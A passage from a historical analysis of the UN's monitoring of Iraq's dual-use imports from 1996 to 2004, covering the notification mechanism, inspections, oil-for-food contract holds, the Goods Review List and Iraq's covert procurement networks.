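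Comparing reports could not reveal a sale that neither Iraq nor the supplier's government had reported, and better forms or a faster computer would not have changed that. This limit would matter little if all missing reports were accidental. If Iraq and the suppliers' governments each forgot one report in ten, independently of each other, the joint unit would on average receive both forms for 81 of every hundred sales, one form for 18 and neither for one. The joint unit could tell from the 18 mismatches that reporting was poor.

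When Iraq conceals a purchase, the two missing reports have a common cause, because a secret purchase needs a seller who keeps silent or does not know that the goods are going to Iraq. Suppose that both sides report 90 of 100 sales perfectly and that Iraq buys the other ten through a broker who tells nobody. The joint unit would receive 90 matching pairs and no mismatches, exactly as it would if Iraq had made only 90 purchases and declared them all. A clean comparison is therefore reassuring only about the sales that were reported.

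UNMOVIC (2006) later wrote that import monitoring had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert dual-use goods to prohibited activities. That claim is plausible for goods that inspectors had recorded and could revisit, but any confidence about unreported goods had to come from inspections and outside information.

The drafters wrote that Iraq or its suppliers might attempt a "total circumvention of the mechanism", and they relied on inspection powers to deal with it. UNSCOM and the IAEA could search any point of entry, or any other place in Iraq, without notice, and could make Iraq hold a consignment unopened until an inspector arrived. Records of reported imports made these searches more useful, because once inspectors had tagged or recorded the fermenters they knew about, they could spot an unrecorded one, even in a dairy that had a legitimate use for it.

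If inspectors found an item whose import Iraq should have reported but had not, the import itself counted as a breach of the monitoring plans. There would also be a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought the item for prohibited purposes, which made it liable to disposal under the same rules as prohibited weapons equipment. Inspectors therefore did not have to prove that Iraq had intended a prohibited use, such as growing anthrax in a tank. Without this rule, Iraq could have answered every discovery with a civilian explanation, since dual-use goods nearly always have one.

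The presumption gave Iraq a stronger reason not to conceal imports, since it could lose a fermenter that it might have kept by declaring it. It did less to deter suppliers, because the mechanism set no penalty for a company that failed to report. A broker who had already been paid risked punishment only under his own country's law.

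## Notifications and inspections together, 1996 to 1998

Iraq had to begin reporting its purchases of listed goods by 26 May 1996, and all other states had to begin reporting their sales of these goods to Iraq on 1 October. In the four months between, the joint unit in New York received reports only from Iraq.

UNSCOM and the IAEA were still learning how goods entered Iraq. They sent experts to Baghdad to explain the forms and set up a resident export/import group at the monitoring centre there, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (October 1996). In May 1996 a visiting team also inspected the facilities that handled Iraq's imports, so that UNSCOM could adapt the procedures to the way shipments moved. Similar teams went in 1995 and in November 1996.

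### Silence as readiness

The Security Council had set no date for supplier states, and waiting for every government to confirm that it was ready might have taken years. So on 18 July Ekéus wrote to Council members and Iraq's former major suppliers that he would recommend a start on 1 October unless enough governments told him in writing by 15 September that they could not meet that date. Only one replied that it was unready, and UNSCOM did not name it.

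The duty to report began for every government on 1 October 1996, whether it had briefed its exporters or ignored the handbook. This common start date got the mechanism going, but it meant that Russia's duty began thirteen months before its own rules made even a breach of the embargo illegal.

The joint unit was not very ready either. UNSCOM's headquarters staff had tripled since 1991 but still worked in the same office space, which UNSCOM had called a fire hazard in April. In October, UNSCOM complained that the lack of room had severely limited the number of experts it could bring in for the unit, but did not say how many it had. Money was also short. The UN's regular budget did not cover the unit's costs, and UNSCOM expected to start closing down its work in Iraq in January 1997 unless the oil-for-food programme began by then. The oil sales that would bring more dual-use goods into Iraq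 would therefore also have to pay for checking them.

### Seventy-five transactions

How much did the mechanism handle? In October 1996 UNSCOM told the Council only that Iraq had made "a number of notifications", mostly of chemical materials. Six months later UNSCOM (1997) used the same phrase for Iraq and the supplier governments together. A figure came in October 1997, when UNSCOM (1997) reported that the joint unit had received notification of some 75 transactions so far. (It also wrote that the mechanism had been running for 18 months on the Iraqi side, but from 26 May 1996 it was little more than 16.)

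A transaction could produce several forms, since Iraq and the supplier's government each had to report the planned sale and later confirm the arrival or the export. UNSCOM did not say how many governments reported the 75, how many transactions had forms from both sides, or how many pairs of forms disagreed. This omission is serious because comparing two independent reports was what the mechanism added to the older inspections.

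The planners had prepared for up to 2,000 shipments a year. Even if all 75 transactions fell within the mechanism's first full year and some involved several shipments, the joint unit handled only a small fraction of that number. The embargo probably accounts for most of the difference, because Iraq could still buy listed goods only with the 661 Committee's approval. UNSCOM noticed, however, that oil-for-food was already increasing the volume.

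UNSCOM had many inspectors for such a small number of purchases. The resident export/import group carried out about 130 inspections inside Iraq in the six months to October 1997. These included visits to points of entry, but UNSCOM gave no separate totals for ports, border posts, customs offices or traders. The chemical, biological and missile groups made about 570 inspections in the same period, so the import group accounted for almost a fifth of UNSCOM's monitoring visits. It often joined the other groups on inspections, which made sense because a customs specialist may not be able to tell a corrosion-resistant reactor from an ordinary one.

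The group carried out 130 inspections in half a year, so it had time to look at everything in the 75 notifications and to make return visits. Doing this for 2,000 shipments would have been much harder. UNSCOM warned in the same report that monitoring everything on its lists might one day require "much greater resources". It was already having trouble finding qualified inspectors for some of its groups.

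The notification forms could help only with equipment that Iraq did not already have, and most of its dual-use equipment had arrived before the mechanism existed. By October 1997 UNSCOM had tagged 893 pieces of biological equipment, 323 of chemical and 143 of missile equipment, and it was monitoring thousands more without tags. A weapons programme that needed a fermenter could have taken one from a dairy, much as Al Hakam had taken its fermenters from a veterinary laboratory.

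### How inspectors caught a misused machine

The case of three industrial chillers shows what tagging could do. They came from Al Hakam, which UNSCOM demolished in May and June 1996. Iraq asked to keep them for hospitals, and UNSCOM agreed and tagged them. Iraq then moved one without giving the 30 days' notice required for tagged equipment. When UNSCOM asked about it, Iraq said the chiller would serve an industrial plant's production lines. UNSCOM put a camera on it, and on 17 September Iraq asked for permission to send all three to hospitals after all.

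UNSCOM had a record of the chiller, where it belonged and the use Iraq had promised. The discrepancy with that record was enough, so nobody needed to show that Iraq wanted the chiller for a weapon. A notified import would have left the same kind of record.

Tags disappeared from pieces of dual-use equipment twice within a short period in 1996. Inspectors also found items they had no record of, including a biological laboratory unit at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research site. In the six months to April 1997, they visited sites that held several hundred undeclared pieces of dual-use equipment. UNSCOM did not say when these had entered Iraq, so they can't all be counted as failures of import reporting. Many may have been old machines that Iraq had left out of its declarations.

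UNSCOM found that factories had often given accurate information to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which had then altered it and left things out. Inspectors could discover this by comparing Baghdad's declaration with a factory's own papers and what its staff said. During the same six months, Iraq made this comparison harder by telling its sites to refuse entry to inspectors unless someone from the Directorate was present, and by trying to require the Directorate's approval before inspectors could take documents they had found.

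In 1997 the chemical monitoring group found glass equipment that Iraq had imported for its prohibited chemical weapons programme, presumably before the Gulf war. The group had been inspecting Iraqi plants since October 1994, so the find suggests that an undeclared import could go unnoticed for more than two years.

### The local market

UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq had diverted declared imports to prohibited programmes while the mechanism and the inspectors worked together. But it also reported several cases from this period in which Iraq had obtained listed goods outside the mechanism. Iraq said it had bought them on the "local market", its name for private traders inside the country who sold foreign goods to state bodies.

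The joint unit could not have discovered these purchases from its files, since nobody had notified it of them. Inspectors had to find the goods in Iraq and then establish that they were missing from both the inventory and the notifications. Paperwork could also reveal an unnotified purchase, because a notified machine was supposed to have copies of its import documents at the factory, while one bought from a trader might have only a local receipt.

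These cases fall into the last of the four possibilities for reporting, in which neither Iraq nor the supplier's government files a form. An exception was possible in principle if a European company sold a pump directly to a private trader in Baghdad and its government reported the sale. The joint unit would then have held the supplier's form without an Iraqi one, and could have sent inspectors to the trader. If the trader had instead bought the pump from a merchant in a neighbouring country, the unit would have had neither form.

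The explanation was plausible. A factory manager who needed a spare part under an embargo may well have sent someone to the bazaar, and the trader may not have known that anyone had to report the sale. UNSCOM had expected Iraq to need new administrative rules, if not new laws, to carry out its side of the mechanism. By April 1997 Iraq still hadn't even passed the law that the monitoring plans already required, which would forbid Iraqi citizens and companies to work on prohibited weapons. Iraqi officials repeatedly assured UNSCOM that the law was no problem and would follow.

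Iraq had given the same explanation before, however, and it was false in most of the cases that UNSCOM uncovered in 1995. It was also hard to disprove, because Iraq's secret buyers could look exactly like private traders. In 1997, after some 15 months of denial, Iraq admitted that its intelligence service had taken part in covert purchases of prohibited material, and UNSCOM knew that front companies and individuals on contract had done some of the buying. If a missile plant showed inspectors a receipt from a Baghdad trading firm, they could not tell from the receipt whether the firm was an ordinary importer that had found a customer in the plant or the plant had ordered the goods abroad through the firm.

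Inspectors needed access to the firm's records, or to the people who had arranged the purchase, to tell the two apart. In June 1997 they went to sites belonging to the intelligence service and two other security organisations with links to concealment or secret buying. Iraq refused them entry to three sites that month, and it produced only one of the 18 people they asked to interview. When a team finally got into the intelligence service's directorate for clandestine operations on 29 September, the director said that his organisation only did research and analysis, but UNSCOM had information to the contrary.

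Iraqi officials lost little by letting inspectors into a border post or a yeast factory. But tracing unreported purchases led inspectors to the offices Iraq guarded most closely, where it could cite national security as grounds for refusing them access.

Iraq could point out that the goods could be harmless even if its explanation was false. A state plant might have used a trader only to avoid the 661 Committee, and put the pump to civilian use. The presumption of guilt in the 1996 rules let inspectors act against the pump anyway, but it is not evidence of Iraq's motive.

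### The verdict of "very successful"

UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's import/export mechanism and, in the *Observations and Lessons Learned* chapter of its compendium, judged it "very successful in the monitoring of imported dual-use items". It gave no figures with this judgment and did not say what would have counted as failure.

The verdict is easiest to defend for declared goods, because inspectors had time to visit them and UNMOVIC knew of no diversion. Still, 75 transactions is a small sample. If 4 per cent of declared purchases had been going to weapons work, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that none of the 75 did. The lack of known diversions is therefore evidence against a rate much higher than 4 per cent, provided that inspectors would have noticed every case. At the 2,000 shipments a year the planners had in mind, 4 per cent would be 80.

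UNSCOM made a more modest claim at the time. In both its 1997 reports, it valued the mechanism mainly as a trial of the system before sanctions ended, and in the second also as a reminder to supplier governments of their duties. The drafters had designed the mechanism for heavy trade, which never came while UNSCOM's inspectors were in Iraq.

Very little evidence supports the word "successful" for undeclared goods. Inspectors found several cases, but these discoveries alone don't show whether Iraq made few such purchases or made many and hid most of them.

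Inspectors could have estimated the share of listed imports that escaped the mechanism by visiting factories and stores at random and recording every listed item that had recently arrived from abroad. If they had found 40 such items and the joint unit held forms for 36, the estimate would have been about a tenth. This method doesn't rely on the seller's honesty, so it would have covered purchases that neither side reported. But it requires inspectors to see a fair sample. During 1997 UNSCOM recorded deliberate efforts to hide items after its teams had arrived at a site, so the result would have been a lower limit. Even a lower limit can't be calculated from UNSCOM's half-yearly figures from 1997, because they don't separate new imports from old equipment.

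UNMOVIC also credited the inspections as a whole with deterring Iraq, citing interviews with Hussein Kamel and other senior Iraqis. Kamel's testimony can't support the verdict on the mechanism, since he gave it in Jordan after his defection in August 1995, more than seven months before the Council adopted resolution 1051. It does support the more general point that Iraqi officials feared discovery by inspectors on site.

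Another sentence in the chapter suggests that its assessment may be too generous. It says Iraq engaged in prohibited missile activities "only" between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away. But two sentences earlier, the chapter describes hidden missile projects from 1992 and 1993, which stopped once monitoring was fully working. Gharbiya's guidance instruments were also arriving in Baghdad in the summer of 1995, a year after missile monitoring became operational. The claim may refer to production and not purchasing, but a history of import monitoring should cover purchasing too.

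The same chapter is more critical of UNSCOM's headquarters in New York, where a small staff both prepared the inspections and assessed the results. From 1994, they had little time to absorb information from outside. Finding an unreported purchase usually meant connecting an intelligence tip or a foreign company's records with something an inspector had seen, and headquarters quite possibly already had some of that evidence.

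On the available record, the mechanism worked well for a small number of declared purchases with inspectors nearby, so calling it "very successful" overstates the evidence.

### Iraq's account and its critics

Iraq presented itself as a cooperative party that UNSCOM treated unfairly. Its delegation spent much of an October 1996 meeting on passages in UNSCOM's latest report that it considered too negative. In March 1997, Ekéus protested about threats to UNSCOM's helicopters. The Deputy Prime Minister, Tariq Aziz, replied that nobody should read a deliberate pattern into the incidents. He had told the officials concerned to avoid repeating them. In April, Aziz formally stated that Iraq had no objection to the basis of monitoring and remained committed to it.

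Assurances alone did not persuade Ekéus, who warned Aziz at the April meeting that if Iraq's performance kept getting worse, UNSCOM might no longer be able to regard the monitoring system as operational. Iraq needed a working system before it could hope for an end to the oil embargo. That October, UNSCOM conceded that the incidents were relatively few among more than 700 inspections, but objected that any deliberate obstruction reduced its confidence in all the other inspections.

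Iraq answered the more serious charge of concealment by blaming Hussein Kamel, who was by then dead. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, Al-Saadi (1998), an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, argued that the government had learned only from Kamel's defection that he and others had been keeping back documents and materials. But UNSCOM had already recorded Aziz's acknowledgement that he himself had decided to deny the biological weapons programme and to reveal it only in July 1995, which made Iraq's account harder to believe.

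Another Iraqi complaint has held up better. Iraq said that a few governments had too much influence over UNSCOM, that its inspectors were gathering intelligence those governments might use against Iraq, and that inspections served to prolong sanctions indefinitely. UNMOVIC later acknowledged a "strong perception" that UNSCOM was not fully independent and was influenced by the United States and, to a lesser degree, Britain. National governments had seconded and paid nearly all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors, whereas UNMOVIC employed its own under UN contracts.

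The complaint mattered especially for import monitoring because the forms contained trade secrets. A member state, which UNSCOM did not name, had developed the joint unit's database and made it available. By April 1997 UNSCOM had arrangements to keep the information confidential, which answered part of the concern Russia had raised at the vote. But an exporter who suspected that a competitor's government could read the forms had a reason to report as little as possible, even if the suspicion was wrong.

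In April 1998, the two monitoring bodies gave the Council contradictory accounts of how far Iraq had cooperated in eliminating its weapons, according to *UN Maintains Sanctions on Iraq As Security Council Split Grows* (Diamond, 1998). The Council kept the sanctions in place. Iraq answered UNSCOM's report that month with 87 pages of comments.

### The inspectors leave

By then the inspections had already been through one crisis. On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced conditions that UNSCOM (1998) called unacceptable, and on 6 and 7 November it stopped the Baghdad monitoring centre's teams from inspecting sites in the area. For a time it also refused to admit American inspectors.

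After work resumed, the IAEA carried out 243 nuclear monitoring inspections, most without warning, at some 137 locations between April and October 1998 (IAEA, 1998). It had never inspected 37 of these locations before, despite almost 1,540 inspections over four years.

Relations with UNSCOM broke down during the same months. Iraq restricted its cooperation on 5 August, and on 31 October it announced a halt to all of UNSCOM's activities, this time expressly including monitoring (UNSCOM, *Chronology of Main Events*). On 14 November it withdrew both decisions and promised full cooperation. *The Iraq Crisis* (Butler, 1998), a letter to the UN Secretary-General dated 15 December, reported on how well Iraq had kept that promise. Richard Butler had succeeded Ekéus as UNSCOM's chairman in 1997.

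The inspectors left Iraq that month. The duty to notify continued, but nobody from UNSCOM or the export/import group could any longer inspect the goods described on the forms that reached New York.

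## Screening oil-for-food contracts, 1996 to 2003

While the joint unit compared notifications, other UN officials in New York processed requests to sell Iraq many of the same goods. Most of Iraq's lawful imports came through the oil-for-food programme, which the Security Council created in April 1995 with resolution 986. Iraq accepted the terms in May 1996, began selling oil under them that December and received the first goods in March 1997. The notification system only informed the monitors, but every oil-for-food purchase needed approval, and a single government could refuse it. After the inspectors left in December 1998, this approval process became the main UN check on Iraq's lawful dual-use imports.

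### A contract's route to the border

Buyers of Iraqi oil paid into a UN-controlled escrow account that Iraq could not lawfully access, but Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers. It sold $64.2 billion of oil over the life of the programme, and about $34.5 billion of this went on goods for the centre and south of the country, according to *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005). The three men led an inquiry that the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, set up in response to allegations of corruption in the programme.

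Iraq drew up a distribution plan for each six-month phase of the programme, and the Secretary-General approved it. An Iraqi ministry that wanted a corrosion-resistant pump for a water-treatment works, for example, could buy one only if it was in the plan. The ministry signed a contract with a foreign manufacturer, whose government forwarded it to the UN secretariat through its mission in New York. The Office of the Iraq Programme was in charge there from October 1997. Its customs experts checked the contract's price, whether it matched the plan and whether money was available, then wrote a report for the 661 Committee.

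The Committee also heard from the weapons monitors, who told it through the import mechanism of possible dual-use items. They used the same lists as for notifications, which programme officials called the 1051 list.

Committee members then had two days to object to a contract for food or medical supplies, and seven days for anything else. If nobody objected, the sale could go ahead, as it could under the notification mechanism, but here any of the fifteen members could block it. In August 1990 the Committee had decided to act only by consensus, for reasons that are unclear from its minutes, and this gave every member a veto. In the Security Council itself, only the five permanent members have a veto, and nine votes are enough for a decision.

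Once the Committee had approved the contract, the manufacturer could ship the pump to the port of Umm Qasr or to one of three border crossings, from Turkey, Jordan or Syria. The bank could pay the manufacturer only after private inspectors under contract to the UN had certified the pump for entry. This gave honest exporters a stronger reason to submit their papers than they had under resolution 1051. It made no difference to smugglers, because Iraq paid them with money from outside the programme.

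### Holds

A Committee member that had doubts about a contract could block it or put it on hold. A hold stopped the sale until the member lifted it, and the procedure set no time limit for holds.

The United States placed about 90 per cent of the holds and the United Kingdom about 10 per cent. These shares are estimates that Volcker and his colleagues took from interviews with officials. The British share may have been a little higher by value. In November 2000 the Foreign Office minister Peter Hain told Parliament that Britain accounted for $0.3 billion of the $2.2 billion then on hold, or about 14 per cent (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 November 2000 vol 357 c130W*, 2000).

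Many members never put a contract on hold, and most relied on the United States and Britain to find the dual-use items. According to a former French ambassador to the UN, only those two governments received the complete contracts, because they had asked for them. In Washington, the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined every application. One American official acknowledged to Volcker and colleagues that his government defined dual use more broadly than other members did.

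A Dutch official suggested that the United States was using holds to pursue regime change. A Portuguese official found the holds restrictive but saw no malice in them, since only the Americans and the British had the staff to screen contracts. Holds were also placed for reasons unrelated to weapons, such as suspected front companies, inflated prices or needing more time to read long documents.

The value of contracts on hold rose from $2.2 billion in November 2000 to some $3.7 billion by the following May, as UN News' *Iraq* reported, and to over $5.4 billion, across 2,202 contracts, in late June 2002. That was about a seventh of the value of all the contracts the UN had approved since the programme began.

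The programme's expansion probably caused part of the growth. In 1996 Iraq could sell only $2 billion of oil every six months, and it spent the proceeds mainly on food and medicine. In December 1999 the Council removed the ceiling, and by 2002 the programme covered 24 sectors, including electricity, telecommunications and housing. Goods for these sectors, such as generators and telephone exchanges, are much more likely than flour to have a military use.

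In one week of May 2001, the new holds included contracts for diesel locomotives and FM radio equipment, and a single $147 million electricity contract accounted for much of that week's rise in the total value of contracts on hold. Committee members often cited potential dual use or a lack of technical specifications as reasons for holds. Vehicle contracts were also commonly held. In one week of 2002, the total fell from $5.32 billion to $5.27 billion, which UN News attributed to the release of many contracts for vehicles, buses and minibuses.

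### The Goods Review List

The Council first tried to shorten the queue in December 1999, when resolution 1284 introduced "green lists" of goods with no foreseeable military use, such as food and medicine. The Office of the Iraq Programme could approve these itself, while all other goods still went to the Committee.

Resolution 1409, which the Council adopted unanimously on 14 May 2002, reversed this. It introduced the Goods Review List, a catalogue of items with possible military uses. The list ran to 332 pages, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. Only items on it now needed the Committee's approval. UNMOVIC and IAEA experts read each contract, and if they found no listed item, the Office approved the sale. Committee members could ask for a copy of the contract afterwards, but they could no longer stop the sale.

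If the experts found a listed item, the supplier could delete it from the contract, ask for approval of the remaining goods, or let the Committee decide. The Committee was also supposed to consider how a refusal would affect civilians.

The new procedure was quick when the paperwork was complete. For its first four months, to 31 October 2002, the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *The Humanitarian Programme in Iraq Pursuant to Security Council Resolution 986 (1995)* (2002) gives averages of 1.4 working days for registration, three for the Office's own check, and 3.8 for the experts' review. By then the experts had reviewed 3,148 contracts.

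| Result of the review by 31 October 2002 | Contracts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No listed items, approved | 1,891 | $2.42 billion |
| Waiting for technical details from the supplier | 1,152 | $3.22 billion |
| Listed items found | 108 | $0.32 billion |
| All contracts reviewed | 3,148 | $5.93 billion |

(The first three rows add up to three too many, because three suppliers removed the listed items and then received approval.)

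UNMOVIC's quarterly reports have less detail. In its *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), UNMOVIC wrote that experts had reviewed some 2,000 contracts left over from the old system, in addition to those arriving daily. It did not say what share contained listed items and referred readers to a report by the Secretary-General.

That report, the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to paragraphs 7 and 8* (2002), gave the share as 3.3 per cent of contracts and 4.6 per cent of their value. The second figure seems to be a mistake, since $323 million is 5.4 per cent of $5.93 billion. Both percentages also understate how often the experts found listed items, because they count more than a thousand unfinished reviews as having found none. Among the 1,996 contracts whose review was finished, 5.4 per cent contained listed items, and these made up about 12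 per cent of the value of the 1,996.

The listed items were mostly heavy vehicles, but they also included veterinary vaccines, corrosion-resistant pumps, respirators, and testing and control equipment. By the end of October the Committee had decided 25 of the 108 contracts. It had approved 12, all on condition that somebody verified the end use, and refused 13, but 25 cases are too few to say much about the approval rate for the rest.

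The review also showed that about one in ten of the old holds with a result involved goods on the new list. The experts reassessed 1,847 held contracts and cleared 760, worth just over $1 billion. The cleared contracts covered medicines, laboratory supplies, medical and water-treatment equipment, generators, pumps and vehicles. Another 83 contracts contained listed items.

But this sample leaves out the strongest cases, the contracts that had been on hold because of items on the 1051 list. The Office returned these to the suppliers' missions instead of sending them for reassessment. There seem to have been about 350 of them, and with them included, more than a third of the holds with a known outcome concerned goods on one list or the other.

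The experts needed more information on another 1,006 held contracts, worth over $3.3 billion. In many cases, an American or British official had probably faced the same vague description of the goods. If a supplier wrote only "set of tools", it was hard for anyone to rule out a dual use. Some of these contracts proved harmless once the details arrived. By January 2003, according to United Nations figures, 999 formerly held contracts, worth more than $1.7 billion, had no listed items and had been approved.

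The experts dealt with more than 3,000 contracts in four months, although over half of these were old holds. The joint unit had handled only about 75 transactions by October 1997. The experts had to read every contract to find the 108 with listed goods, whereas under resolution 1051 governments and Iraq were supposed to pick out the listed goods before reporting.

The United States soon wanted changes to the list. In November 2002, after a demand from the Pentagon, it insisted on renewing the programme for 90 days instead of the usual 180, as MEES's *US Insists On Linking Oil-For-Food Program With Revised Goods Review List* (2002) reported. The Council revised the list on 30 December in resolution 1454, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The additions included all-terrain tyres and satellite navigation jammers.

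The same resolution required the Office to set consumption levels for materials such as growth media, certain antibiotics, some pesticides, and atropine, a medicine that is also an antidote to nerve agents. The Office could approve purchases up to those levels itself, but anything above them went to the Committee, according to UNMOVIC's next quarterly report, *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003). UNSCOM had reasoned the same way about the missing growth media, but officials could now apply the test before the goods left the supplier.

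### Did holds harm civilians?

Critics argued that the holds kept Iraq from repairing its water, power and health services. The clearest evidence concerns medicine. In November 2002 the Secretary-General reported that Iraq was short of reagents and of drugs given before anaesthesia because of Committee members' dual-use concerns, and he named no other cause. He attributed shortages of leukaemia and cancer drugs to dual-use concerns, erratic deliveries and the Iraqi government's failure to set aside enough money.

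The evidence on water and power is less direct. The contracts that the experts cleared in 2002 included water-treatment equipment, pumps and generators, so holds had delayed some useful goods that were not on the new list. At the time, water supplies were still inadequate in quantity and quality, an estimated 500,000 tonnes of raw or partly treated sewage flowed into the rivers every day, and most of the country still had power cuts. The Secretary-General did not say how far the holds had caused these problems.

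Conditions had also improved while the holds were growing. Between 1996 and 2002, the share of underweight children in the centre and south fell from 23 to 10 per cent. City residents had 197 litres of water per person per day, up from 166 in 1997, and generating capacity in the centre and south had risen by 900 megawatts in a year. These gains came from the contracts that were approved, and the recovery might have been faster without the holds.

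By late 2002, a shortage of money was at least as serious an obstacle. Iraq's oil exports had fallen from over 2 million barrels a day in 2000 to under 1 million in some months, partly because Iraq had suspended them for 30 days and was in a dispute with the Committee over prices. As a result, 1,552 approved contracts worth $2.98 billion had no funds, including $560 million for electricity, $309 million for health and $286 million for water and sanitation. The Secretary-General criticised Iraq for raising its budgets anyway, mostly for sectors that already had enough.

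If the UN had approved every pending application that October, the account for the centre and south would have been short by more than $10 billion, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme. Lifting all the holds at that point would mainly have added to the contracts waiting for money. In 2000, when Iraq was exporting twice as much oil, a hold was more likely to delay goods that Iraq could have paid for. Even then, Hain told Parliament, Iraqi bureaucracy was reportedly holding up $1.1 billion of goods the Committee had already approved.

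Hain defended Britain's holds by saying that it normally lifted them after receiving assurances about how Iraq would use the goods (Hansard's *HC Deb 14 November 2000 vol 356 c607W* (2000)). But for almost four years after December 1998, no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspector was in Iraq to check such an assurance. UN humanitarian staff did observe the distribution of goods, and the Committee often relied on that kind of observation. By October 2002 it had approved 1,233 contracts worth $2.89 billion on condition of end-use verification, and some or all of the goods had arrived for 821 of them.

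The Secretary-General conceded that the observers had a heavy workload. He expected fewer items to go to the Committee under the new list, which would allow "more thorough monitoring" of those it chose for verification.

The best evidence supporting the states that placed the holds came out only after the war. Iraqi officials told Volcker and colleagues that the country's leaders had often instructed civilian ministries to buy goods for the defence ministry, the military industries and the intelligence service, none of which could lawfully use the programme. The ministries most often bought vehicles, especially trucks, and the Ministry of Agriculture was one of the largest buyers. So the American and British suspicion of vehicle contracts had some basis, though it must have looked petty to many other members.

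Trucks for the army are not prohibited weapons, and the officials' accounts don't show that Iraq used these purchases to make any. The trucks had also gone through the approval procedure, on contracts that named a civilian ministry as the buyer.

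## Illicit purchases without inspectors, and how they came to light, 1999 to 2004

The civilian ministries that bought trucks for the army sent their contracts to the UN in New York, but Iraq bypassed the UN entirely when it bought missile engines and guidance equipment. It paid with money the UN did not control and brought the goods in through neighbouring states. Most of these purchases were discovered only after inspectors returned in November 2002, or after the invasion of March 2003, when investigators could read Iraq's files.

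### Forms that Iraq filled out and kept

After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept reporting their sales. Iraq stopped reporting, but according to UNMOVIC its officials continued to fill out the forms for nearly four years without sending them. In October 2002 Iraq submitted the unsent forms and its overdue half-yearly declarations, which gave totals for its purchases of listed goods.

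UNMOVIC did not explain why Iraq had kept up this work. Officials may have been following routine, or the government may have wanted to be able to resume reporting quickly if the Council offered something in return.

Before 1999, if a supplier reported a sale and Iraq did not, this was a warning that Iraq might be hiding the purchase. Once Iraq stopped reporting, every notified sale lacked a matching Iraqi form, so the joint unit could no longer tell a hidden purchase from an ordinary one. The unit could still add up the reported sales, but with nobody in Iraq it could not check, for example, whether a fermenter had reached the yeast factory named on the supplier's form.

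UNMOVIC could not compare the two sets of forms until late 2002, and a comparison three years late can't prevent much. For example, a factory could have misused a fermenter in 1999 and cleaned it long before an inspector saw it. UNMOVIC's two histories don't give the number of forms or the share that matched.

### Money outside the UN account

The Military Industrialization Commission, the state body that ran Iraq's weapons factories, could not lawfully buy through the oil-for-food programme, so Iraq needed other income to rearm. The US-led Iraq Survey Group investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the invasion. *Regime Finance and Procurement*, a chapter of its 2004 report, puts Iraq's income from outside oil-for-food at more than $11 billion between the early 1990s and March 2003.

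More than $7.5 billion of the total came from "protocols", agreements under which neighbouring governments took Iraqi oil in exchange for goods and cash. Kickbacks and surcharges connected with the oil-for-food programme brought in $2 billion, cash sales and smuggling of oil $990 million, and other surcharges $230 million. (These add up to about $10.7 billion, but the first figure is a minimum.)

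The estimates vary a good deal in quality. Protocols with Syria and Turkey began in 2000, and one with Egypt ran in 2001 and 2002. For these three, the Survey Group had records of the money Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization collected. It had much less for Jordan, as it explained in the annexes published with *Iraq Economic Data (1989-2003)*. It assumed $400 million a year from 1991 to 1995. Half was the average yearly growth of Iraq's debt to Jordan, and the other half was an estimate of the trade Jordan financed. For 1999 to 2001 it had invoices but no receipts, so it counted 70 per cent of the invoiced amount, based on what Iraq collected in the following two years.

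The figure for kickbacks was also an estimate. Under this scheme, which began in 2000, suppliers returned roughly 10 per cent of a contract's value to Iraq. The Survey Group started from the $31 billion of goods delivered under the programme and subtracted the UN's own purchases for the Kurdish north. It then divided the remaining $29 billion among the programme's six-month phases in proportion to oil earnings, and took 10 per cent of the amounts for the phases in which the scheme was running.

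The $11 billion total includes income that the Survey Group did not consider illicit. The UN knew about the Jordanian protocol, and the annexes count it only to give a complete record of Iraq's revenue. For 1991 to 1995 alone, the protocol adds $2 billion, half of it money that Iraq owed. The total is therefore better read as an estimate of what Iraq earned or borrowed outside UN control.

Saddam Hussein also used some of the money to reward loyal supporters rather than to buy weapons. The Commission's budget gives a better idea of how much more the factories could buy. One of its senior officials told the Survey Group the budget rose from $7.8 million in 1996 to $350 million in 2002 and $500 million in 2003. He also said the Commission had about $365 million in foreign currency, of which $300 million came from the oil trade with Syria, Jordan and Turkey.

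### The buyers and their routes

The Military Industrialization Commission answered directly to the presidency and ran 36 manufacturing companies. Its headquarters had nine directorates, including the National Monitoring Directorate, the inspectors' Iraqi counterpart. The Commission was therefore responsible for telling the UN what Iraq had bought, even though it had the most to hide.

Much of the Commission's purchasing was surprisingly open, according to *Regime Finance and Procurement*. Each year, factory managers listed the foreign goods they needed. The Commission handed out tenders at the Baghdad trade fair and advertised them in Iraqi trade papers. A committee met every evening to bargain the bids down, and in later years the Commission set up a second committee to handle the volume of imports.

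For weapons and other sensitive goods, the Commission turned to the intelligence service, whose officers abroad looked for sellers. Saddam approved this arrangement in November 1997, while UNSCOM's inspectors were still in Iraq.

The Commission's trading companies handled the purchases. The most important was Al-Basha'ir, founded in 1991 and headed by a former intelligence officer. It sold building materials, food and generators as a cover for buying military equipment, and investigators found its name on hundreds of contracts for weapons and dual-use materials. It often prepared two sets of papers, one for the real goods and one for something harmless. In one case it described spare parts for tanks as air-conditioning systems.

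The Commission also bought through private firms, the "local market" that inspectors had come across before 1999. According to UNMOVIC's compendium, such purchases dominated Iraq's procurement after the inspectors left. Some of the traders were not fully independent of the state, because state trading companies owned shares in foreign firms or had close ties to local ones. An Iraqi official could truthfully say that a factory had bought a pump from a Baghdad merchant, even if the state had arranged the import.

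The Iraq Survey Group identified eight countries that entered this trade between 1998 and 2003. Companies in Russia, North Korea, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan and Egypt became important suppliers of military or dual-use goods, while Yemen helped pass goods on to Iraq. Syria was the main route in the last years before the war, and high-ranking Syrian officials provided false end-user certificates.

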